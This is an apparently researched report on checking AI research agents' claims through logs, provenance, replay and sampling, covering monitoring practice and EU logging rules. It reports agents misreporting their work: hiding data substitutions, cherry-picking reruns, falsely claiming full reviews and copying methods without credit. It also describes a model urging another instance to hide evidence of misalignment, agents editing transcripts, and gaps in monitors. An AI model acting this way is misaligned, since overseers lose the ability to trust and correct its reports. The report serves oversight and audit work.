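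Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers from five research systems, including ScientistOne, which they had built themselves. The method description matched the code in 14 of 15 papers from ScientistOne and in 20% to 80% of the papers from the other four systems. Before ScientistOne writes a paper, it makes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a log line, score, citation or experiment. A program checks the tags, and there is another check after the system has written the paper, because rephrasing can introduce new errors.

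A program that runs successfully supports a claim only if it tests what the claim describes. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes a paper's claim, the artifact someone runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artifact, but the artifact may use different data from the claim or test only one case. An agent that keeps revising its program until it passes can make the program match the claim even less without anyone noticing.

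Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built a system called ReAgent that checks a paper's claims against its code and the results of running it. ReAgent first breaks the paper into claims about methods, data, settings and results, and looks for the code behind each one. It can flag, for example, a method that the code never uses or test answers that leaked into the training data. It then runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper. It may repair file paths and the software environment, but may not change the method.

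The team started with 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They excluded 92 as unverifiable, mostly because a data set or trained model was unavailable. They checked the other 96 by hand to establish the right answers, using AI models to suggest possible faults.

Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those had a problem in the code, such as a mismatch with the paper's description. A check that only ran the code would have passed all eight, while ReAgent caught seven of them by inspecting the code.

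ReAgent correctly judged the code in 78% of repositories, the results in 91%, and both in 71%. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent running on the same model, correctly judged both in 35%. But only 28 of the 96 repositories had faulty code, so a program that approved every repository would have been right about the code 71% of the time. ReAgent's published rates imply that it caught 23 of the 28 faulty repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Its warnings therefore justify having a person check the code, but they don't establish that the code is faulty.

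ReAgent also distinguishes a wrong result from a run it couldn't complete. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the process. It marked the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

An audit of this kind could still miss the invented agent's mistake, because only the log of the original run would show the crash. The training script for B would contain a loop over ten seeds, which matches the report. If all ten finished when ReAgent reran the script, the claim of "ten seeds" would pass both stages, even though the agent had averaged only nine.

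### Research packages built for checking

These audits work with whatever files the agent happened to leave. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose that agents produce a structured package, which they call an agent-native research artifact (ARA). An ARA has four main folders:

- `logic` holds the claims and the experiments meant to test them.
- `src` holds the code, settings and software environment.
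- `trace` holds the decisions, failed attempts and changes of direction.
- `evidence` holds the raw results and logs.

Each claim must include what would disprove it and point to its supporting experiments. In the invented case, B's crash would appear in `trace` as well as in the logs. Tags show whether a person or an AI suggested something, and whether an AI carried it out. At the end of each work session, a language model fills in much of the package from the conversation, so an overseer should trust the raw logs more than the model's account of them.

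Liu and colleagues propose three levels of checking. First, a program confirms that the required fields exist and that every reference points to something that exists. If the claim of ten seeds had to list ten score files, this step would find the missing one within seconds. Second, an AI reviewer judges whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Third, another agent repeats the main experiments on a small scale. It gets the code but not the `evidence` folder, so it can't copy the expected numbers.

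Liu and colleagues tested how useful the packages were to other agents. On 450 questions about existing research, agents with an ARA answered 93.7% correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents with the paper or a similar write-up and any available code. The gap was widest on questions about failed attempts, where agents with an ARA scored 81.4% and the others 15.7%, because the ordinary materials mostly left those attempts out. In a test of reproducing results from 15 papers, agents with an ARA scored 64.4% and the others 57.4%. The packages drew on extra material, including experts' lists of missing details, so these gains come from more information as well as better organisation.

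The tests did not measure whether an ARA helps an overseer catch false claims. Agents invented results in one of the 15 reproduction runs with an ARA and in two of the 15 without. That difference is too small to show that the format makes agents more honest.

### Turning claims into tests

He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, add executable tests to these packages with a program called ARATest. Someone, usually an AI agent, first writes a declaration that states exactly what a claim requires, including the quantities to compare, the cases the claim covers, and the allowance for rounding. ARATest then runs the comparison with fixed code and returns "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive". For a violation, it also saves the numbers that decided the result so anyone can repeat the check.

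The text of one published paper reports that a method trains 8.4 times as fast as another, but the paper's results give training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Rounding can't explain the difference, so ARATest returned "violated". The paper's authors confirmed the error, and a second paper's authors confirmed a similar one.

He et al. tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 ARAs. For 54 of these claims, an AI reviewer accepted the declarations and ARATest could connect the claim to evidence. Of the 54, 32 held, eight failed, and 14 were inconclusive. Four of the failures came from the original papers or their data, and the other four came from errors an AI model made when converting the papers into ARAs, such as swapping two column headings. An overseer who finds a violation should therefore check the original files before blaming the researcher.

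Half of the inconclusive results came from rounding. An overseer with only the rounded averages, 74.1 and 71.0, also couldn't confirm the 3.1-point difference in the invented report. Each average could be off by up to 0.05, so the real difference could be anywhere from 3.0 to 3.2, and the overseer would need the unrounded scores to calculate it exactly.

ARATest did much better on errors that the team planted. It found all 553 in tables from two papers, while a language model found 342, or 319 when it could use a calculator. In many of its misses, the model rejected the claim because of a different error in the same table. ARATest raised no false alarms on 19 correct tables, but a false-alarm rate of up to about 15% could produce the same result. All these tests started from correct declarations, and writing those is the harder part.

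ARATest can also have an agent rerun the original code. In six such tests on two papers, four claims held and two tests were inconclusive. One of the four claims concerned a statistical method that should detect a difference between two samples at an average rate between 0.13 and 0.23. One seed gave 0.235, but the average over three seeds was 0.2075, so the claim held. A test that required every seed to fall within the range would have wrongly rejected it. To make sure the test could fail, the team also shuffled the data labels to check that the rate would drop.

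A larger automated campaign was much less reliable. Only seven of its 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports, and some of those seven reused a seed or data order from the original study instead of trying a new one. AI agents reviewed all the declarations, so the study doesn't show how many a human expert would accept.

In the invented run, an agent could declare that "ten seeds" requires exactly ten completed runs of B. ARATest would count nine and return "violated". Before it can count, someone has to notice the claim and connect it to the completed runs instead of the plan, as with Yin and colleagues' claim-aware profile.

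## What a model could still misstate in an intact record

Suppose the overseer finds B's missing seed, and the agent corrects its report to "B beats A by 3.1 points, averaged over ten seeds of A and nine of B." Nobody has altered the record, a replay gives the same figures, and every number traces to the right file, but the corrected sentence could still mislead a reader about the two methods.

The record alone is enough to catch many false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents against the messages and tool calls that came before them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They also built a detector that uses the same records. It scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases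 and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model given a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims.

That score covers only claims that can be settled from the records, because the team used the same records to decide the right answers. Yang and colleagues also collected a separate set of 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The team couldn't classify 56 of these, about one in seven, because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

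The table applies five kinds of misstatement that can survive in an intact record to the invented comparison.

| What could be wrong | What the record shows | What it lacks | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data are invented or unsuitable | The file that B used, and its hash | Whether the contents are genuine and suit the question | A separate system fetches the data from the source |
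| The agent reported the best of many comparisons | Each recorded comparison | Which one the agent meant to report before it saw the scores | A count of all runs, and a plan fixed beforehand |
| The score doesn't measure what the report describes | How the script calculated the score | Whether the score means what the report implies | Fresh test data held by the overseer |
| Some of the work happened off the record | The recorded part | The rest | An independent repeat |
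| The agent's stated reason didn't drive its choice | The reason and the choice | What caused the choice | A plan fixed beforehand, or repeating the choice with one thing changed |

### Invented or unsuitable inputs

Every lineage has a first entry, and the record can't trace anything before it. If method B trained on a file of customer reviews, the harness can save the file's hash and the command that downloaded it, but these don't establish that customers wrote the reviews. A replay wouldn't establish it either, because it would use the same file and get the same score.

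Luo and colleagues found that both automated research systems they tested, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, sometimes changed their input data without disclosing it. They gave the systems an artificial classification task in which they had deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong. With 30% wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test answers. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored 71%, but its code showed that the system had instead used only part of the data. In another run, Agent Laboratory made up its own data set, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion. Neither run's finished paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 also cut down or replaced the data in several runs,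 and its papers sometimes left this out.

A provenance record would have exposed these substitutions, since the code and logs contained them. It would help less with data that were already false when they arrived, such as reviews a website had generated with a language model.

The operator can have a separate system fetch each data set from its original source and store a copy that the agent can't change. If the agent then uses a shortened version or one it made itself, the hash won't match that of the stored copy. A match shows only that the agent used what the source supplied, so someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the source is reliable and the data suit the question. In the earlier example, where the test questions were also in B's training data, both files could be genuine copies and pass this check.

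### The best of many runs

Suppose A and B are equally good, but the difference between their averages varies by chance from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected difference in a single comparison is zero. But if the agent repeats the whole comparison ten times and reports only the result most favourable to B, that result will show B ahead by about 3.1 points on average, even though all ten comparisons are real and the reported one replays exactly.

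Tracing the lineage of the 3.1 points won't reveal the selection, because the links lead only to the runs behind the chosen comparison. The other nine comparisons are in the record but not in that chain, so the overseer has to ask for every run the agent made, not just those that produced the result.

The research group Epoch AI found undisclosed selection in InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent new methods for training AI models. Owen and Bye report in their October 2026 summary that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a method comparable to Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a method humans invented recently, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper about it.

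According to *Beyond fabrication*, when the agents struggled to make progress, both reran almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. This made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. That fell to 15% when the researchers counted only the part of the method that followed the rules and allowed for its slower training.

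The researchers found the selection by reviewing the submissions and reading the transcripts, so an intact record did expose it. But they had to check every result to be sure. The computing cluster's own job list could lead an overseer to the same problem sooner, for example by showing forty near-identical jobs behind one reported score.

A count of runs doesn't show which ones belonged in the comparison, because agents have good reasons to make trial runs and fix faulty ones. To determine that, the overseer needs the plan that the agent stated before training began, which should include the grounds for leaving out a run. If the agent reports a comparison that wasn't in the plan, the overseer can ask why.

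Reporting the best run can be acceptable if the report discloses it, because readers can then allow for it. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of agents' ability to innovate, openly reports the best valid score from three runs of each agent. In the invented case, if the two methods were equally good, the best of three comparisons would still put B ahead by 1.7 points on average.

Choosing the run with the highest score can also favour rule-breaking. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a disproportionate share of the highest scores came from runs that broke the rules. It recommends auditing all the runs before ranking them, because auditing only the winner happens after violations have affected the ranking.

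### Scores that measure something else

Suppose the agent reports that B makes the model "better at arithmetic", but the test consists entirely of two-digit sums. Even if the harness saved every question and answer and the averaging script is correct, the record contains no evidence about other kinds of arithmetic, such as long division.

Coding agents often overstate narrow results in this way. Of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues could classify, 69% overstated the success of a task, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now be there for other programs to find. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. A careful reader of the record could have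 spotted the faulty code, but restarting the server was a more direct test.

Sometimes the record is complete, but people disagree about how to score what happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR flagged some of Sol's attempts as cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR removed them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The 11.3-hour estimate was itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 40 hours.

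METR could identify the flagged attempts because it had a detailed record that included the model's raw reasoning. But replaying the attempts would give the same actions under all three scoring rules. METR's standard rule counted cheating as failure. A fixed rule like this keeps an evaluator from choosing the most flattering figure afterwards, but it doesn't make the measurement reliable. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

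Testing on new data can reveal that a score holds only for the data the agent worked with. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents improved a program using one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. A perfect record of their work on the first year's data would not have shown this. If B's lead over A shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 3.1 points to about one.

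The overseer can hold such data back from the start. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents repeatedly revise a policy (a rule for choosing actions in a simulated environment) and get feedback only from training cases. A server keeps another 16 cases per environment to choose the best version of the policy, and a further 32 to give it a final score. The benchmark also records accepted and rejected submissions, so an overseer can count the attempts. But if the hidden cases resemble the training cases too closely, they can share the same weakness, just as a hidden set of two-digit sums would not test long division either.

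AI reviewers are getting better at finding faults in research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on studies of the effects of public policies. The first reasoning models detected about 30% of the errors, while the best model in July 2026 detected 99%. The 99% figure comes from tests with a single error per paper and doesn't include false alarms. It also doesn't measure how well a reviewer would do when the material it reads lacks the evidence of an error.

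### Work outside the record

If the invented agent had trained B on an unrecorded second machine and deleted the poor results, the record would be intact but incomplete. The overseer could ask someone else to train both methods from the agent's written instructions, using new seeds. If the deleted runs were typical of B, B's new average would probably be lower than the one the agent reported.

One repeat may not show whether the original agent hid poor runs. If B's lead disappears when someone repeats ten seeds, one of the two comparisons may just have been unlucky. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting the benefit of a newer model would take about 21 runs with each model, and that telling apart agents that used the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

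An agent can also draw on knowledge it acquired before the record began. Epoch AI gave the InnovationEval task to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO or say it had built on existing work. Because Astra was working from memory, a lineage graph would have no link from its method to the SDPO paper.

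Owen and Bye still found evidence in the record, because Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". An independent repeat would not have revealed the copying, because a copied method works just as well the second time. A better way to check a claim of invention is to give the model a problem whose solution appeared after its training ended, as Epoch AI did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent can also claim work that left no entry in the record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's final response either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The team found this by comparing the agents' responses with their transcripts. A missing entry is good evidence that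 an agent didn't open a file if the harness logs every way of opening one.

The team had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. An overseer can also plant defects when the logs may be incomplete, because they test the review directly. This works only for tasks such as reviewing, where the overseer can prepare the material in advance.

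### Stated reasons and actual causes

A harness can save the exact reasoning a model wrote before making a choice, but *Beyond fabrication* cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. Suppose the invented agent wrote that it had chosen a test because it was "the most representative", when it would have chosen whichever test came first on the list. The record would still show a sensible reason followed by a matching action.

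Luo and colleagues looked for the causes of such choices by asking Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 test sets 1,000 times, shuffling the list each time. In 82% of the 945 attempts that produced a choice, it picked the first four on the list. The influence of the order became clear only across hundreds of attempts, because any single choice could easily have looked reasonable.

In a test of The AI Scientist v2, researchers varied whether the list of test sets included the best previous score on each. The system chose from the easiest of five difficulty groups 18% of the time without those scores and 47% of the time with them. High previous scores apparently led the system to choose easier test sets.

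Luo and colleagues used a similar method to show that both systems preferred to report experiments with high test scores. They took five experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. This kind of test is stronger evidence of what drives the systems' choices than any explanation they could have written.

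Like restoring a run to a midpoint, these experiments show a tendency but not the cause of a particular decision. Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current agents, but an overseer could run the same experiments on a newer model.

Agents can also misstate why a method worked. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol described their new mechanisms in detail, although these did little. A later model, Fable 5.1, presented one change as its main innovation, but it contributed little to the method's score. An overseer can test such an explanation by removing the change and training again. If the score stays about the same, the explanation is probably wrong.

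A plan fixed beforehand can make the agent's motive less important. Suppose the plan for the invented comparison allowed the agent to leave out a run only if the machine failed. If B's tenth run crashed because training became unstable, leaving it out would break the plan, whatever reason the agent gave. The overseer could correct the comparison without knowing why the agent left the run out.

### Error or intent

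The record seldom shows whether a false statement was a mistake or an attempt to mislead. An agent that forgot B's crash and one that deliberately left it out could write the same sentence and leave the same score files.

Most of the measured cases look like careless reporting. *Beyond fabrication* compares the misattributed numbers in agents' papers to errors in human research, which are common and mostly inadvertent. Luo and colleagues sometimes saw systems replace the measure the user had asked for, but found no evidence that the systems did so to make their results look better. Agent Laboratory logged a practical reason for making up its own data, then left the substitution out of its paper.

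*Beyond fabrication* found little sign that longer runs in themselves caused reporting errors in the 135 papers from *Into the Unknown*, even though records get messier and more detail drops out of the agent's context during a long run. Longer runs did have lower integrity scores, but the relationship almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for which agent had written each paper. The agents that took longer also tended to report less accurately.

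InnovationEval is harder to explain as carelessness. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A model that knew about the problem during training may also no longer have had it in context when it wrote the report. Other cases may be more serious. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges instances of GPT-5.6 "fabricating research results".

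An overseer who has found many errors by one agent can check whether most of them make the agent's own method look better. If honest slips are equally likely to make it look better or worse, the chance that at least 18 out of 20 will make it look better is about 1 in 5,000. Such a pattern would be strong evidence of bias, but not necessarily of intent, because the agent might check disappointing numbers more carefully than welcome ones, as people often do.

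The overseer has to correct a false claim whether the agent made it carelessly or knowingly. The distinction matters more for deciding how to supervise the agent afterwards. Clearer file labels and automatically inserted numbers can prevent careless errors, but an agent that knowingly misreports its work needs checks that don't rely on what it discloses.

### Agents that know what is recorded

A model might adapt to having its actions recorded. If an agent knows which actions the harness logs, it could behave well in those and differently elsewhere, or tailor its stated reasoning to the people who will read it. The record would then be accurate but unrepresentative, and an overseer who relied on it might become more confident in the agent without good reason.

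Some evidence supports this concern. In a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the OpenAI agents that tried to alter their own transcripts. These cases show that models sometimes try to influence what overseers find, but not how often a model changes the work itself because of what the harness records.

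The InnovationEval transcripts, by contrast, suggest that the model was not carefully shaping its record, because it wrote that it was fishing for better checkpoints. METR regards the openness of Sol's bad behaviour as a positive sign about some of OpenAI's practices, such as not training against the model's written reasoning. Avoiding such training reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. But METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean record from a newer model may therefore mean that the model behaves better, or only that it appears to.

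Outside checks are useful here because most of them don't depend on how the agent behaves in the log. A more careful transcript doesn't raise B's score on test questions that the agent has never seen. An operator can also test for adaptation directly by giving an agent the same tasks with different descriptions of what the harness records. If its reports are accurate only when the description mentions detailed logging, the overseer should not assume that its recorded work is typical of the rest.

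## Putting the record to use in an organisation

An organisation that runs thousands of agents has to decide who or what will read their records, how long to keep them, and which claims to check. Some AI laboratories have described how they monitor the agents their own employees use. These accounts are better evidence of current practice than product descriptions, which cover what software can do but not whether anyone relies on it.

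### What laboratories log and who reads it

At OpenAI, an automated monitor reads the steps that internal coding agents take. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming. People therefore had to review at most about one case in 10,000.

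OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, along with other incidents. But employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how much the monitor missed. A commenter on a forum version of OpenAI's account, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, also questioned judging the monitor by employee reports. The share of planted misbehaviour that the monitor catches would be a better measure.

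Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* has sections on automatically monitoring employees' use of Claude Code and on monitoring pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). A 2026 Anthropic risk document also covers monitoring during training and evaluations. Much of this monitoring is "offline", meaning software reads the record after the agent has acted.

The coverage has gaps. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report from the company, notes that the monitoring doesn't reach all agent use and there are simple ways to disable it. One incident involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in a part of its systems where it sampled only 0.2% of activity. If the sampling was random, the monitor had a 1 in 500 chance of reading any single bad conversation,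 and there would have to be about 350 of them before it was more likely than not to read even one.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic describes the weaknesses only in an unredacted version of its report. This is reasonable, since publishing them could help a model or an intruder avoid detection, but it means outsiders can't judge how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

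A check can also be off for months while people assume it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one such gap lasted eleven months. An operator testing its recording routes should therefore also confirm that the alerts arrive.

It is harder to establish how long the laboratories keep their records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four security evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet because of a configuration error. One happened in January 2026 and Anthropic discovered it only in August, so the company must have kept at least some evaluation transcripts for more than six months.

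Companies that build their own agents can't rely on the model's provider to keep a full trace. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that Anthropic can see whole sessions in Claude Code but can't reliably link the separate requests that other developers' agents send to its models. Many also have trouble with the logs they do hold. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

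### A record that the customer can check

Halo-record is a free, open-source package for companies that sell AI agents. It adds a line to a hash-chained file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval (Zorz, 2026). A customer can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

The vendor could still delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain, so an outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund the work by offering a hosted witness service.

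Kuan says vendors volunteer for such checks because it helps them close sales. He also says the project is early and most adopters are engineers and security researchers trying it out. The design is public and anyone can test it, but the commercial benefit is still mainly a developer's claim.

The package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original values. If a vendor had run the invented comparison of methods A and B, the customer could confirm that nobody had changed the entries since the witness last stored a hash. The customer would still need the scores from the vendor to check the 3.1 points.

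### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some systems for hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Under the Act, a company that develops such a system is a provider, and one that uses it is a deployer. A company that builds and runs its own agent can be both.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act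 gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems.

Two other articles set the retention period. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period.

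None of these duties applies yet. Those for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

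The three articles don't require anyone to make an agent's claims replayable. A company could comply without storing the model's replies or linking the statements in a report to their evidence. An agent that compares training methods inside a company probably wouldn't count as high-risk. If it did, the logs might show B's crash, but the law wouldn't require anyone to check the claim of ten seeds against the logs.

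Six months is also short compared with how long some problems stay hidden. If Anthropic had deleted each evaluation transcript after exactly six months, the January transcript would have been gone by August.

The amended Act gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over some companies, including many that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. The Office can enter their premises, copy their records, demand explanations, and order them to retain data. These powers could help an investigation, but an order to retain data doesn't help if the company has already deleted the log or never made one.

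### Draft standards for agents' logs

Two draft standards could make the European requirements more specific. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. According to its summary, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events.

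Other proposals are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained format with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. The IETF listed the first version as an individual submission, so it had no official standing as a standard. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for an agent's messages and session details. A draft from Ericsson and Fraunhofer, with Kuehlewind among its contributors, would connect the user's intent with who delegated the task, who authorised it, and what the agent did.

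These proposals would make logs from different companies easier to compare, but they are about recording events, messages and permissions, and none has replayable claims as its stated purpose. A customer who wants replayable claims should write them into the contract, which could require the vendor to store every model reply, link each important claim to its evidence, and test the analysis in a clean environment before delivery.

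### A routine for reviewing agents' work

The checks that take the least effort should cover every claim. When an agent submits a report, a program can extract the claims and compare them with the plan and the results. Such programs leave many true claims unverified, so the overseer needs a rule for unverified claims. One reasonable rule is that nobody acts on such a claim until a person has checked it.

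The overseer should then re-execute the work behind a sample of the claims, including some that passed the automatic check. They should choose the sample after the agent has submitted its report, so that neither the agent nor the operator can take more care with those claims than with the others. Rerunning an averaging script takes seconds, but repeating a training run may take hours. If an experiment has ten such runs, the overseer can re-execute one of them and should state that the check was partial.

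An organisation should fully investigate any incident, such as an action that harmed someone, a sign of tampering, or a false claim that led to an important decision. The investigators should first stop any automatic deletion and copy the records, including those outside the operator's control, such as bills for rented computers. They can then reconstruct the run and find the step where the problem began. They should also follow the lineage forward from any false result, because other reports may have used it.

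The same fault may have affected other runs. Anthropic disclosed three of its four internet-access incidents in July but didn't discover the fourth until August. Searching other runs for a fault has to be mostly automatic. Kuan cites a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which investigators could retrieve only some of the logs of an autonomous agent that took about 17,600 actions in five days. Reading one action a minute, a person would need about 37 eight-hour working days to review them all.

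### How many claims to re-execute

Suppose an agent's report contains 200 claims and the overseer re-executes 20 of them at random. If ten of the 200 are false, the first claim drawn has a 190 in 200 chance of being true. If it is true, the second has a 189 in 199 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives a 34% chance that every sampled claim is true, so the overseer has a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim.

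In general, with N claims of which F are false, and a sample of n:

```
chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The next table gives the results for a report with 200 claims.

| Claims re-executed | If 10 are false | If 3 are false | If 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 27% | 10% |
| 51 | 95% | 59% | 26% |
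| 100 | over 99% | 88% | 50% |
| 190 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

Random sampling is therefore good for detecting widespread carelessness but poor for finding a single false claim. The overseer would have to re-execute almost the whole report to have a 95% chance of finding one. A clean sample is also weak evidence that the rest is sound. Even if 26 of the 200 claims were false, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

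These figures hold only if re-execution always exposes a false claim. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of ten false claims would fall from 66% to about 40%. For claims about what the agent did, such as "ten seeds", the overseer should check the original record instead of re-executing the work.

The sample should always include the claims that would do the most damage if they were false. Suppose the overseer picks the ten highest-stakes claims and draws another ten at random from the remaining 190. Any false claim among the first ten is then certain to be in the sample, compared with a 10% chance if all twenty were drawn at random. The drawback is that the sample covers fewer of the other claims. If ten of those 190 are false, the chance of drawing at least one falls from 66% to 43%.

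That is usually a good trade, because few of the 200 claims are likely to affect a decision. If the company plans to train its next product with method B, the overseer should select B's 3.1-point lead and the number of runs behind it for checking. A claim about how long the agent took to install a library can stay in the random group.

The random group is still useful because people can misjudge which claims matter, and an agent might learn which kinds they usually choose. Random checks also show roughly how often the agent is wrong. If the operator checks 20 random claims from each of 50 reports and finds that 50 of the 1,000 claims are false, the agent's error rate is about 5%. The operator can compare that with the rate for another agent or a later model.

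### Private data, staff and trade secrets

If re-executing a claim takes a reviewer half an hour, a report with 20 claims takes ten hours. A company with 100 such reports a month would need 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers. Most companies will therefore have to reserve this level of checking for reports they intend to act on.

The records can also expose private information about people who never chose to use the agent. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) gives the example of a workplace assistant that reads an inbox, drafts a reply, schedules a meeting and updates a task list. A full trace of that work could include messages from customers, colleagues and relatives. Halo-record removes some private data by looking for common formats, which works well for data such as card numbers but could miss a sentence in which an employee tells a manager about an illness.

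The operator can reduce this problem by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It could keep plans, scores, error messages and hashes for years, but delete screenshots and private messages after a few months unless an investigation needs them. However, the deleted material might have explained an incident that nobody had noticed yet. Operators should set these periods separately for each kind of agent, since one that reads medical files needs a different balance from one that trains small models on public data.

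Monitoring agents also means monitoring the employees who use them. A trace records what employees typed, when they worked, and how quickly they approved each action. The approval times could help an investigator check whether anyone read a dangerous request before approving it, but a manager could also use them to judge an employee's productivity. If employees expect that, they may move their work to tools the company doesn't log, which would make the record less complete.

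Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. It would be sensible to give the same notice about any agent's logs, including who can read them and why. An automated monitor can screen the logs first and pass only suspicious cases to people, preferably in a safety or security team rather than the employee's own managers.

Operators limit what they show to outsiders because a trace may contain trade secrets, such as unreleased methods, customer data or the company's source code. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes research software that exports a work session as a package and lets the researcher leave out some of the contents. The package lists what is missing. The software doesn't allow some exclusions, for instance when the same content appears in other evidence that it can't safely separate.

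In a controlled test, both full and partial packages preserved the links between each version of a result and its review. These links show which version was reviewed, since a reviewer may have approved an earlier version of a file but not the latest one. An ordinary folder with good documentation also supplied the evidence for all seven inspection questions, so a company can do much of this without special software. If a missing file is essential to a claim, an auditor could inspect it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

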